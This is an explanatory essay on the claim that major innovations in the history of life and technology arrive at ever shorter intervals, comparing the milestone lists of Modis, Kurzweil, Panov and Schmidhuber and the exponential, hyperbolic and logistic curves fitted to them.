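# Exponential acceleration in the history of life and technology: the argument that major innovations come at ever shorter intervals

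## What the argument claims and where it came from

The argument from accelerating innovation holds that the major innovations of life and human technology, from the first cells to the computer, have come at ever shorter intervals. It has supporters in futures studies, the history of technology and Big History, a field that treats the cosmos, the Earth, life and humanity as a single history. They generally list the turning points they think most important, date them and compare the gaps between them. An event on such a list is a milestone (some authors prefer paradigm shift, phase transition or biospheric revolution), and the time from one milestone to the next on the same list is an interval.

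A short list with heavily rounded dates shows the pattern.

| Milestone | Time before present (years) | Interval to the next milestone (years) |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 4 billion | 3.4 billion |
| Animals | 600 million | 600 million |
| Language | 100,000 | 95,000 |
| Writing | 5,000 | 4,400 |
| Printing in Europe | 600 | 520 |
| Computing | 80 | |

The date for language is little better than a guess, and specialists would dispute some of the others. But the intervals fall from billions of years to about five hundred years, and they would still shrink under any plausible correction to the dates.

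### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. One can pick out the major innovations and date them.
2. The intervals between them shrink towards the present.
3. The intervals shrink by a regular rule. The simplest candidate is geometric shrinkage, in which each interval is the same fraction of the one before it.
4. One process, at work in life and technology alike, explains the rule.
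5. The rule supports a forecast.

A reader can accept the early steps and reject the later ones. The table above supports the second step but not the third. The second interval is about 1/6 of the first, the third about 1/6,000 of the second, the fourth 1/22 of the third, and the last roughly 1/8 of the fourth. An author could smooth the sequence by adding mammals, primates, stone tools and fire between animals and language, but the regularity would then depend on which events the author chose to add.

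Even if a better list yielded a constant fraction, two unrelated causes could be behind it, one in biology and another in human society. Pierre de Vries, in the blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), thinks world population growth is enough to explain the acceleration of the last two thousand years, but it cannot explain anything that happened before there were people. Knowing the cause would not settle the fifth step either. Biologists understand why bacteria in a dish multiply at a constant percentage per hour, but that growth still stops when the food runs out.

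### Scales and growth curves

Much of the dispute is about how authors draw their graphs. On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts of time. If four billion years make a line one metre long, everything since the invention of writing falls within roughly the last thousandth of a millimetre. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal factors, so the step from 10 to 100 years ago is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. A one-metre logarithmic line from 1 year ago to 10 billion years ago gives ten centimetres to each tenfold step. Computing is then 19 centimetres from the recent end, writing is 37 and the first cells are 96. The present can't be shown on such a line, because it is zero years ago and repeated division by ten never reaches zero.

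The best-known graph of the subject, "Countdown to Singularity", appears in *The Singularity Is Near* by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005). It is a log-log plot, with logarithmic scales on both axes. Kurzweil put time before present on the horizontal axis and time to the next event on the vertical one, and got a reasonably straight line from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. If such a line rises tenfold for every tenfold step across, the interval is proportional to the time before present. For example, milestones 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago are separated by intervals of 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each nine tenths of the age of the older event.

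The authors then fit curves, and three kinds of growth recur. Exponential growth adds a constant percentage per unit of time, so it becomes enormous but stays finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth is proportional to 1/(t* − t), where t is the current year and t* is a fixed later year, and the formula reaches infinity at t*. That year is called the singularity date. It is a property of the fitted curve and implies nothing by itself about superhuman machines. Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve, speeding up until a midpoint and then slowing towards a ceiling. All three columns below start at 1.

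| Year | Exponential (doubles every 20 years) | Hyperbolic (100 divided by 100 − t) | Logistic (ceiling of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 4 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 60 | 8 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 80 | 16 | 5 | 6.4 |
| 99 | 31 | 100 | 7.7 |

The exponential quantity doubles every twenty years. The hyperbolic one takes fifty years to double the first time, twenty-five the second and twelve and a half the third. It stays below the exponential until about year 96, then grows beyond any finite value within four years. The logistic quantity grows fastest around year 63. In its first decades it is hard to tell from the exponential, particularly if the measurements are rough.

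When intervals shrink geometrically, the rate of milestones grows hyperbolically, although authors commonly call the pattern exponential. Suppose the intervals are 40, 20, 10 and 5 years, and so on, each half of the last. Their total never exceeds 80 years, so an endless series of milestones would have to occur before a fixed date. Each time the years left until that date halve, the milestone rate, which is one divided by the interval, doubles, and this is the hyperbolic rule. The change is exponential only when counted by milestone instead of by year. The purest example is in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, where the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber measured history in lifetimes of 80 years. He placed the spread of modern humans from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, the bow and arrow 256 lifetimes before it, agriculture 128, and so on by halves, so the intervals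 run out in 2040.

The journalist Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's log-log chart stopped about thirty years short of the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended its straight line to the previous month and found that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend such a plot, because a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot run into the future, and that the graph was meant only to show past acceleration. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and allowed extrapolation only from graphs with a linear time axis, and only if the technologies needed to sustain the trend are available. Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of continuing acceleration, therefore bases the fifth step on other data rather than on his own milestone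 chart.

### From Henry Adams to Panov

The idea is older than any of these graphs. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his memoirs, the American historian Henry Adams (1904) used coal output to measure social movement. World output had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against the power of ocean steamers. Starting from 30,000 horsepower in 1905 and halving every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which was accurate enough for his purposes. He assumed a doubling time of twenty-five or fifty years for the eighteenth century and something similar back to 1400. Before that, movement was so slight that he could hardly measure it, but he found a stone arrowhead as convincing as a steam engine as evidence that the law went back indefinitely. He left biological evolution to the evolutionists.

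Adams added a number and the conviction that a single law lay behind it, but his evidence was thin. A constant doubling time over sixty years is plain exponential growth, and his claim that the doubling time had itself shortened relied on periods he openly assumed for convenience. He saw that the law might not hold forever, writing that if the human mind behaved like a vegetable, it must reach its limits of growth. He nevertheless later put a date to the acceleration, as *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts in its history of such predictions.

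The word "singularity" entered the argument through a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann that his friend Ulam recalled. In an obituary, *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) wrote that they had discussed technological progress and changes in human life that seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. The sentence is Ulam's summary, printed without quotation marks, and he did not say when they spoke or who used which phrase. Kurzweil nonetheless prints the words as von Neumann's own, dates them to the 1950s and omits the clause about the mode of human life, so the remark covers only technology. If the wording was his, von Neumann contributed a mathematical image of a quantity that grows without limit at a definite point. Ulam mentions no data, list or date. The later and now more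 familiar sense of the word, runaway change brought about by superintelligent machines, comes from the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who published his first statement of it in 1983.

The most popular picture of the idea is Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar of 1977, which squeezes the history of the universe into a single year. With the current estimate of 13.8 billion years, one second of that year stands for about 440 real years, and everything since the invention of writing falls in the last eleven or twelve seconds of 31 December. Korotayev and LePoire, in *The Singularity in Big History*, credit the calendar with making the contrast between slow early change and fast recent change widely known. Its linear scale makes the crowding at the end striking, but the calendar does not test whether that crowding follows any rule.

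Four authors brought that question to prominence between 1996 and 2005. In *The Dynamic Society* (1996), the economic historian Graeme Snooks applied one dynamic theory to both the evolution of life and the growth of human economies, which Adams had treated separately. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, assumed that the turning points on a list are equally important, so that the spacing between them can serve as a relative measure of complexity. He collected thirteen sets of milestones from different scientific sources and fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to them. He writes in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that in the mid-1990s he believed he was the first to discover the pattern, and that he later found "a whole cult" growing around it.

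Kurzweil added the log-log chart and a mechanism. Each technology, he argues, follows its own S-curve and levels off, but a successor takes over and climbs more steeply, so the series as a whole keeps accelerating. He named this the law of accelerating returns and extended it back to the first atoms. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently described his own series of biological and social turning points with a simple hyperbola. This gave the argument a formula with a finite end date, which von Neumann's image had lacked. Korotayev later obtained a similar function for a series running from the origin of the Galaxy to the decoding of DNA.

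### Three readings of the same record

Kurzweil expects the acceleration in the historical record to continue. He holds that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will see on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. A smooth doubling every ten years gives about 14,800 years, which is the same order of magnitude. The rate of change stays finite throughout his account. By "singularity" he means a period in which change outruns unaided human understanding. He compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer cannot easily see.

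In 2005 Kurzweil placed humanity near the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth turns explosive. An exponential curve has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the vertical scale changes. In his 2006 reply, Kurzweil agreed that such a curve looks the same everywhere, and instead placed the knee where growth begins to have large consequences. When the early internet doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, whereas a doubling from 10 million changed the world. This is a fair argument, but it depends on what the technology does at a given size, which a list of milestones does not show.

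Modis, Korotayev and LePoire accept that the pace of innovation has accelerated but expect it to slow. Modis preferred the logistic curve to the exponential one because of the quality of the fit and, as he put it, common sense. Korotayev and LePoire see no reason to expect unprecedented acceleration near the singularity date, which their hyperbola puts at about 2029. They take that year as an inflection point after which the pace of global evolution will slow. *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity* considers growth that continues at a slower rate instead of stagnating. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the same milestones can form the first half of a logistic curve or the run-up to a singularity.

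The turning point has also been hard to date. In 2002 Modis thought that growth had already reached its maximum rate. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) places the peak of complexity itself around the present, and *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) suggests that the rise in novelty may soon begin to slow. Although the three papers measure slightly different things, each puts the turning point close to the date it was written.

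The third reading attributes some or all of the pattern to the observer's position, though its holders disagree about how much. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly grants that life and technology accelerate and denies only that the present is special. He argues that someone who drew Kurzweil's chart in 1800, or when the first cities appeared, would also have seen the line plunge towards their own time. Kelly is right about a straight line of the kind Kurzweil drew, but he goes too far in saying that any log-log graph has a singularity at the present. If the milestone rate doubled every ten years, the most recent intervals would level off near some fixed length and the plotted line would bend flat.

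De Vries argues that an author who spaces events evenly along a logarithmic timeline will get intervals proportional to the time before present, whatever happened in history. He thinks list makers do roughly this when they want to cover billions of years and still include recent events. The resulting pattern is a selection effect, meaning that it comes from how the events were chosen. Schmidhuber suggests that his own list may reflect how people remember the past, with individuals and societies giving equal space in memory to longer stretches of time the further back they look. He also warns that his wish to live until 2040 may have influenced his choice of events. Modis asked in a 2012 book chapter, which he quotes in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, whether there might be no large-scale acceleration at all. He conceded that the natural fading of distant events would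 be enough by itself to produce the exponential pattern of his milestones.

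## The lists of major innovations and how they are made

### Five lists

Modis compiled his first list of 20 events in a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics objected that the choice could be biased. For his 2002 study, he therefore collected 13 data sets with a total of 302 dates. They included Sagan's cosmic calendar, timelines from the American Museum of Natural History and the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and a list by the biochemist Paul Boyer. Modis sorted the dates into time buckets that widen by a constant factor going back, from very narrow ones near the present to ones covering hundreds of millions of years in the age of early life. He chose the buckets so that each would contain one cluster of dates, and he used the peak of each cluster as a milestone. This gave him 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet.

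The 13 sets are not all independent of Modis. He assigned the precise years for Sagan, the museum and Boyer, and the thirteenth set is his own. He added it partly because the other authors had neglected the twentieth century. Only Sagan's list reached it, and that list's final entry combines modern science, weapons of mass destruction and the first spacecraft. The last three milestones, at 100, 50 and 5 years before 2000, therefore rest almost entirely on Modis's judgement. He had no spread of dates from which to calculate their errors, so he used the average error of the other milestones.

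Most of the outside authors were not ranking innovations. Sagan, for example, was filling in a one-year calendar on which a day stands for about 40 million years. He has about one entry per day between the first worms and the first hominids, and one per second from the first Egyptian dynasties to the present, so his intervals do not shrink within either stretch. Modis noticed this and remarked that Sagan seemed to be working through the calendar bucket by bucket.

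Kurzweil took much of his material from other people. Modis (2022), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, counts four figures in *The Singularity Is Near* that present the data behind his own 28 milestones. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, could trace only one of the charts to Modis with confidence. He found the source of another "entirely obscure" and gave up trying to reconstruct its dates. Either way, Kurzweil's charts do not independently confirm Modis's list. Schmidhuber objects that the historians whose lists Kurzweil cites are all contemporary and so presumably share a bias towards recent events.

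Panov's list has 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He largely adopted divisions that specialists had already drawn. The early entries include the beginnings of the Palaeozoic, Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras, the middle ones follow the succession of stone-tool cultures, and the later ones include the beginnings of the ancient world, the Middle Ages and the modern period. Using existing divisions limits the influence of his personal taste. But geologists divide time by rocks and fossils, historians divide it by written records, and neither group meant its periods to be comparable with the other's.

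Schmidhuber started with computing alone. In *The New AI* he listed the greatest moments in computing history and called his extrapolation from them a very naive and speculative guess. He later extended the list to cover 40,000 years of history. He sets each date in advance by repeatedly halving the number of lifetimes, then names the developments that he thinks belong at that date. He claims an error of not much more than 10 percent.

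Some of Schmidhuber's entries miss by more than 10 percent. The slot 640 years before 2040, the year 1400, holds the Mongol Empire, gunpowder, the Chinese fleets, Western printing, the Reformation and the start of the Scientific Revolution. An error of 10 percent allows anything from 1336 to 1464. The Mongol Empire was at its largest around 1279 and the Reformation began in 1517, so both miss by nearly a fifth. Schmidhuber also has modern humans start to colonise the world from Africa about 41,000 years before 2040, whereas Sagan's calendar has seafarers settling Australia 58,000 years ago. When a slot can hold this many events and allow errors this large, it would be hard to find a date that no event fits. *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* (2023) describes a later list of his that begins at the Big Bang and again converges around 2040.

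Modis's newest list, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, covers only humans and has 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to artificial intelligence. To make it, he pooled 128 entries from Sagan, Boyer, his own 2002 set (which he now credits jointly to the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz) and ChatGPT, which supplied 25 milestones for him to check and edit. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. Four scientists, two of them laureates, each suggested one or two additions, and Modis assumes they tacitly approved the rest.

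| List | Entries | Span | Origin of the events | Date used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, 2002 | 28 | Big Bang to Internet | 13 data sets, one his own | Peak of a cluster |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 27 in the version from Modis | Milky Way to Internet | Mostly other authors' lists | As in the source |
| Panov, 2005 | 20 | Origin of life to 1991 | 30 works, mostly Russian | Start of a period, often a range |
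| Schmidhuber, 2006 | 12 | Modern humans leave Africa to about 2020 | His own selection | 80 years times a power of two, before 2040 |
| Modis, 2025 and 2026 | 14 | Fire to AI | 128 entries from three older sets, ChatGPT and four scientists | When society felt the impact, averaged over a cluster |

### What an author has to decide

Every author needs some test of what counts as major. Schmidhuber counts a development as major if it is the subject of a major chapter in history books. In 2025 Modis counted an event as major if it appeared at least twice among his 128 entries, which left 56. This test is less objective than it looks, because it measures how often people mention an event and the lists he used overlap in origin. Modis helped make two of the four main lists, and ChatGPT, another source, learned from text in which such lists are common.

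The author must then decide which events to merge. Modis combines nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA into one milestone in 1950, 50 years after the milestone for modern physics and 45 years before the one for the Internet. The three events are not closely related, and he could have entered them separately. The first nuclear chain reaction took place in 1942, engineers at Bell Labs built the transistor in 1947, and Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953. The intervals from modern physics in 1900 to the Internet in 1995 would then be 42, 5, 6 and 42 years. The twentieth century would show a burst in the 1940s and early 1950s followed by a return to the old rate, instead of a steady pace.

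The canonical list merges events over much longer periods in the distant past than in recent times. One of its 28 milestones, at 430 million years ago, covers the Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which span roughly 200 million years in Modis's sources. In a 2002 study, he named eleven important events between about 800 and 20 million years ago and described their spacing as roughly comparable. The canonical list has only five milestones for the same period. Splitting the Palaeozoic as finely as Modis could have split the 1940s would produce a record with much less acceleration.

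The lists also follow one branch of the tree of life and, later, a few societies. After the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the next milestones on Modis's longer list are the first hominids, the first orangutans and the split between chimpanzees and humans. Three of his 13 sources deal only with primates or human ancestry, which helps explain why the list includes the orangutan but not grasses, whales or songbirds. Without the orangutan, two intervals of about 12 million years become one of 23 million. In recorded history, Modis goes from Egypt and Mesopotamia to Greece, Rome, Renaissance Europe and the French and American revolutions. Panov includes the end of the Communist bloc, which Modis leaves out, and Schmidhuber lists printing in China separately, more than six centuries before printing in Europe.

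Following the human line is reasonable if the question is how humanity came to its present state. But the result is a history of one lineage, compiled by its descendants, and it provides little evidence about the pace of evolution as a whole.

Finally, each event needs a date. An innovation has a first trace, an invention, a period of spread and a moment when most people feel its effects, and these can be thousands of years apart. In his 2025 paper, Modis chose the moment when society began to feel a significant impact. He therefore dates AI to 2023, though researchers had been working on it since the 1950s. Because he also averages over clusters, many milestones in the paper have two dates, one for the whole cluster and one for its major events. Writing and the wheel, for example, are dated both 4,649 and 5,450 years before 2000.

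His lists show how much such decisions can change an event's date. The third column below comes from the 28-milestone list and the fourth from the table Modis published in 2026. Both give dates in years before 2000.

| Event | Range in the 13 data sets | 28-milestone list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestication of fire | 230,000 to 1.3 million | 325,000 | 700,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 100,000 to 1.7 million | 555,000 | 300,000 |
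| Spoken language | 1 million to 2.3 million | 2.2 million | 300,000 |
| Writing | 5,000 to 40,000 | 4,907 | 5,450 |

The 2003 list places the appearance of *Homo sapiens* 230,000 years before the taming of fire, while the 2026 list places fire first by 400,000 years. Modis says the newer dates are more accurate, and some of the change may well reflect progress in archaeology. Even so, the two milestones swapped places and moved by hundreds of thousands of years, yet the intervals keep shrinking on both lists.

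Korotayev dates agriculture to 11,000 years before 2000 and techniques for starting fire to 19,200. He treats the opposite order in Modis's 2003 article as a misprint, but it may not be one. Modis repeated that order in 2022, with agriculture at 19,200 years, and his data for Sagan's calendar put agriculture at 19,000 years. Swapping the two labels does not affect the curve, because only the dates enter the calculation.

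### The assumption that milestones are equally important

To measure complexity, Modis defines the importance of a milestone (I) as the complexity it adds (ΔC) multiplied by the time until the next milestone (ΔT), so I = ΔC × ΔT. He then assumes that all milestones are equally important, which makes the added complexity, ΔC = I/ΔT, proportional to the reciprocal of the interval. He therefore calculates complexity, in arbitrary units, from the dates and this assumption, without observing it separately.

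The origin of life came about two billion years before the first cells with nuclei, and the milestone that combines DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy came 45 years before the Internet. Modis's formula therefore implies that this later milestone added more than 40 million times as much complexity as the origin of life. It is hard to think of an everyday sense of "complexity" in which that could be true.

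The complexity attributed to a milestone also depends on when the next one occurs. In 2022 Modis expected the milestone after the Internet in 2033, an interval of 38 years. Once he had accepted AI as a milestone of 2023, the interval became 28 years, and the complexity attributed to the Internet rose by about 36 percent although nothing about the Internet had changed. Modis points out this effect himself.

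He originally defended the assumption of equal importance by appealing to Pareto's rule, according to which 20 percent of causes account for 80 percent of effects. He argued that if a list contains only the very largest milestones, they will be of comparable size. But Pareto's rule implies that they would differ greatly, as the largest fortunes in a country do. If importance follows the rule exactly, the rule applies again within the top fifth of events, so a fifth of those events would account for four fifths of their combined importance.

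Merging events into one milestone causes a further difficulty. Modis says that when several events share a date, the milestone's importance is the sum of theirs. The combined importance of nuclear energy, the transistor and DNA would then have to equal exactly that of the invention of agriculture, which may have a milestone almost to itself. In 2026 he called the whole method a heuristic and argued more modestly that the milestones are broadly comparable in weight, even if not identical, because each reshaped later human development.

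The modest version may be good enough for the broad claim of acceleration. The intervals on the longer list fall from six billion years to 45 years, a factor of more than 100 million, and an event three times as important as its neighbour would hardly affect so large a decline. The modest version is much less adequate for Modis's claim that the growth of complexity is now turning. The last four intervals, from the Industrial Revolution to AI, are 125, 50, 45 and 28 years, and errors of a factor of two or three in importance could create or remove a turning point there. The broad claim would also be weaker if authors accepted less and less important events as they approached the present, because the errors would then no longer be random.

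### Language, writing and computing

Speech leaves no fossils, so researchers infer its age from skulls, tools and behaviour. The estimates cited here differ by as much as a factor of 23. The palaeoanthropologist Phillip Tobias, one of Modis's sources, dated speech to 2.3 million years ago. Modis dated the entry in Boyer's list to one million years ago and later settled on 300,000, while the short table at the beginning of this subject used 100,000.

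When the intervals in a short list shrink quickly, changing the date of one innovation affects the interval after it proportionally far more than the interval before it. If animals are dated to 600 million years ago and writing to 5,000 years ago, moving language from 100,000 to 2.2 million years ago shortens the interval before it by less than half a percent, but lengthens the interval after it from 95,000 years to about 2.2 million.

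The problem is harder to see in longer lists. On the 2026 list, language and *Homo sapiens* share a milestone at 300,000 years ago, between fire at 700,000 and the first burials at 100,000, which gives intervals of 400,000 and 200,000 years. If language were listed separately, a date of 100,000 years ago would make it coincide with the burials, and a date of 2.2 million would put it before fire, at the start of the list. Because the milestone also marks the appearance of *Homo sapiens*, Modis can keep it at 300,000 years ago no matter when people began to speak.

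Writing should be the easiest of the three to date, because early texts are themselves the evidence. Most of Modis's sources that date it put it at 5,000 years ago, and the museum puts it at 6,300. The astronomer Jean Heidmann is the outlier at 40,000, presumably because he counted signs from the age of cave painting. Even the gap between 5,000 and 6,300 affects whether the intervals shrink. On the 2026 list, writing falls between agriculture, at 10,070 years ago, and classical thought, at 2,536. If writing is 5,000 years old, the second interval is about half the first, but if it is 6,300 years old, the two are nearly equal.

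| Date for writing (years before 2000) | From agriculture to writing | From writing to classical thought | Second interval as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (most of the sources) | 5,070 | 2,464 | 49% |
| 5,450 (Modis, 2026) | 4,620 | 2,914 | 63% |
| 6,300 (the museum) | 3,770 | 3,764 | 100% |

The three dates differ by only 1,300 years, and none is absurd. Yet the interval halves with the first date, much as Schmidhuber's scheme requires, while the museum's date gives no acceleration between the first farmers and the Greeks.

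The history of computing is well documented, but it is hard to decide what counts as an invention. Schmidhuber begins with Wilhelm Schickard's mechanical calculator of 1623, followed by Charles Babbage's design for a programmable machine in 1834–40, the theory of computation and the first working program-controlled computers in 1931–41, and the World Wide Web in 1990. Measured from the middle of each date range, the intervals are 214, 99 and 54 years, each about half the one before. He leaves out the transistor and the faster switches that followed because he considers them predictable, incremental progress.

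Modis, by contrast, makes the transistor one of the main events of a milestone, and none of his lists includes the computer. If the transistor of 1947 is added to Schmidhuber's series, his final interval of 54 years splits into 11 and 43, so the last interval is about four times as long as the one before it. The gap between printing and computing also depends on what counts as the start of computing. The author Richard Coren, whose 13 "critical transitions" Modis used to check his own list, placed printing in 1445 and digital computing in 1945, 500 years apart. If computing starts with Schickard's calculator instead, the gap is 178 years.

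### Two lists without a common source

Korotayev writes that he had "lots of complaints" about how Modis and Panov describe, select and date their milestones, and that at first he had serious doubts about the whole exercise. He changed his mind after comparing the two lists.

Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, and neither knew of the other's project. Korotayev compared Modis's references with those in the Russian version of Panov's work and found no overlap. Modis used only works in English. Of Panov's 30 references, 18 were by Russian scientists, nine were Western works in Russian translation, and three were in English. Korotayev left out Panov's later English version to keep the comparison clean, because it also cites the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which Modis had used.

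The lists also differ widely. At least seven of Modis's milestones have no counterpart in Panov's list. Only the origin of life has more or less the same name and the same date in both. Both lists have a milestone in 1950, but Modis's marks DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, while Panov's marks the beginning of the information economy. Modis has ten milestones between 400 million and 150,000 years ago and Panov has seven, and few of them match. Korotayev nevertheless found that nearly the same curve describes both lists, with singularity dates only two years apart. The intervals on each list also shrink at every step but one.

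This rules out copying and makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from a mistake in one reference book or from one author's tastes. Critics who simply call the milestones arbitrary have to explain why two arbitrary choices agree so well.

The two men may still have shared a habit of selection. Both set out to cover billions of years in 20 to 30 steps and to end within their own lifetimes, and both followed the line that leads to industrial society. A list with those aims needs long steps at the beginning and short ones at the end. Their separate references are not separate evidence either, since Russian and Western textbooks describe the same fossils and divide the past into the same geological eras. The differences between the events they chose can also support either side. Korotayev takes the agreement as the sign of a law strong enough to show up despite poor choices of milestones. But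 if the curve hardly depends on which events an author picks, it may come from the way authors space them.

Modis's data include a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History, which is a fairer test because the museum made it to give visitors a sense of time, not to identify turning points. Like Panov's list, it has 20 entries, which allow 18 comparisons between one interval and the next. The interval lengthens once on Panov's list and seven times on the museum's, although the museum's intervals still fall from billions of years at the beginning to a few thousand at the end. Both lists show acceleration, but it is much less smooth on the museum's.

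## The curves fitted to the intervals

### A worked example

The table gives the dates of the 14 milestones that Modis listed in 2026, in years before 2000, and the interval from each to the next. The last two columns divide each interval by the time from its start to a fixed zero year, which is 2000 in one column and 2050 in the other.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Interval (years) | Share of the time left to 2000 | Share of the time left to 2050 |
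|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fire | 700,000 | 400,000 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2. *Homo sapiens*, language | 300,000 | 200,000 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3. Burials | 100,000 | 60,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4. Rock art | 40,000 | 29,930 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5. Agriculture, cities | 10,070 | 4,620 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 6. Writing, the wheel | 5,450 | 2,914 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 7. Classical thought | 2,536 | 1,121 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 8. Zero and decimals | 1,415 | 928 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
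| 9. Renaissance, printing | 487 | 287 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 10. Industrial Revolution | 200 | 103 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 11. Modern physics | 97 | 46 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 12. Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 51 | 46 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| 13. Internet | 5 | 28 | none | 0.51 |
| 14. Artificial intelligence | −23 | | | |

The intervals fall from 400,000 years to 28, but measured as shares of the time remaining until the zero year, 2000, they show almost no trend. The first twelve shares lie between 0.44 and 0.90 and average 0.60. From almost any point on the list, the next milestone arrives after a little more than half of the remaining time. For example, the 60,000 years between burials and rock art and the 287 years between the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution are nearly the same share.

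The thirteenth step, from the Internet to AI, doesn't fit the scheme. The Internet comes five years before the zero year of 2000 and AI comes 23 years after it, so the interval is 5.6 times the time supposedly left. A share above one has no meaning here. If the zero year is moved to 2050, a date picked only for illustration, all 13 shares lie between 0.31 and 0.75.

The change of zero year barely affects the older milestones. Fifty years is a tiny fraction of 100,000, so the first seven shares change by at most 0.01. But the share for nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor drops from 0.90 to 0.46, so the best-fitting zero year depends on the last few milestones. The zero year must also be later than the last milestone, so authors who add a milestone after it have to choose a later zero year.

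### From a constant share to a hyperbola

If the share were exactly constant, the whole pattern would follow from one rule. In *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, Panov (2005) states that rule using the time left until the zero year, which he calls t*. The time left at each milestone is the time left at the previous milestone divided by a constant, α.

1. If T is the time left at milestone 0, the time left at milestone n is t* − tₙ = T/αⁿ.
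2. The next milestone leaves only 1/α of that time. The interval is therefore (1 − 1/α) × (t* − tₙ), a fixed share of the time left. Because the time left shrinks by the factor α at every step, the interval does too, and this is geometric shrinkage.
3. The milestone rate is therefore C/(t* − t), with C = α/(α − 1), which is hyperbolic growth.
4. Solving the first equation for n gives the number of milestones so far: n = A − c ln(t* − t), where A is a constant, ln is the natural logarithm and c = 1/ln α.

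Panov's value for α is 2.67, which makes the share 0.63. With 1,000 years left, the next milestone comes after about 625 years, leaving 375. The one after that comes about 235 years later, leaving 140, and so on.

For this value of α, C is 1.6 and c is 1.02. They differ because the third step assigns the rate of a whole interval to its start, when the time left is longest, whereas the fourth treats the count as a smooth curve. Korotayev reports calculations by Alexey Fomin in which placing the rate at the middle of each interval brings the constant closer to 1. Moving the rate within the interval changes the height of the curve but not its shape.

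The number of milestones grows very slowly, because every tenfold cut in the time left before t* adds the same number, about 2.3 with Panov's α. A series that began four billion years before t* would have reached only its 22nd milestone a year before t* and its 28th a day before. Infinitely many more would have to fit into the last day. Taken literally, the formula becomes absurd only at the very end, and it can describe the preceding billions of years quite well.

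Hyperbolic growth also accelerates more strongly than exponential growth as the rate rises. A rate that has doubled rises twice as fast as before if growth is exponential, but four times as fast if it is hyperbolic, because the increase is then proportional to the square of the rate.

### Exponential per milestone and exponential per year

Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential, but Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, objects that the curve in Kurzweil's own charts is a hyperbola. When only the vertical axis is logarithmic, exponential growth is a straight line and hyperbolic growth bends upwards. When both axes are logarithmic, as in Kurzweil's chart, hyperbolic growth is a straight line. A few pages after these charts, Kurzweil prints a graph of a hyperbola to explain what mathematicians mean by a singularity, and Korotayev finds it puzzling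 that he did not recognise the same shape. Korotayev thinks the hyperbola was hard to see because Kurzweil plotted the time to the next event instead of the rate of milestones.

The word "exponential" is still correct if one counts by milestone. In his 2002 study, Modis fitted an exponential curve to his canonical list, using milestone number in place of time. In that fit, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before, so each interval is a little under half as long as the one before. The next intervals after the end of the list would be 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and so on.

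The table compares this series with one whose milestone rate grows exponentially, by 5.3 percent a year, and so doubles every 13.4 years. Both series start with an interval of 13.4 years.

| Years from the start | Interval, exponential per milestone | Interval, exponential per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4 years | 13.4 years |
| 13.4 | 6.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 19.7 | 3.0 years | 4.8 years |
| 22.7 | 1.4 years | 4.1 years |
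| 24.8 | 4 months | 3.7 years |
| 50 | no milestones left | 1 year |

The two columns are nearly the same for the first 13 years. But the intervals in the middle column add up to less than 26 years, however many there are, whereas the right-hand column can continue for centuries. Modis's exponential curve therefore has a singularity date, around 2026. He noticed that people still alive then would have witnessed all the change that could ever take place, and he thought this absurd.

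Kurzweil's claim that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade describes exponential growth, which a hyperbola can match only for a short while. A hyperbolic rate doubles each time half of the time left before t* has passed. If t* is 2029, the doubling that began in 2005 would take 12 years, which is close to Kurzweil's decade. But the doubling that began in 1829 would have taken a century, and the one that began in the year 29 would have taken a thousand years.

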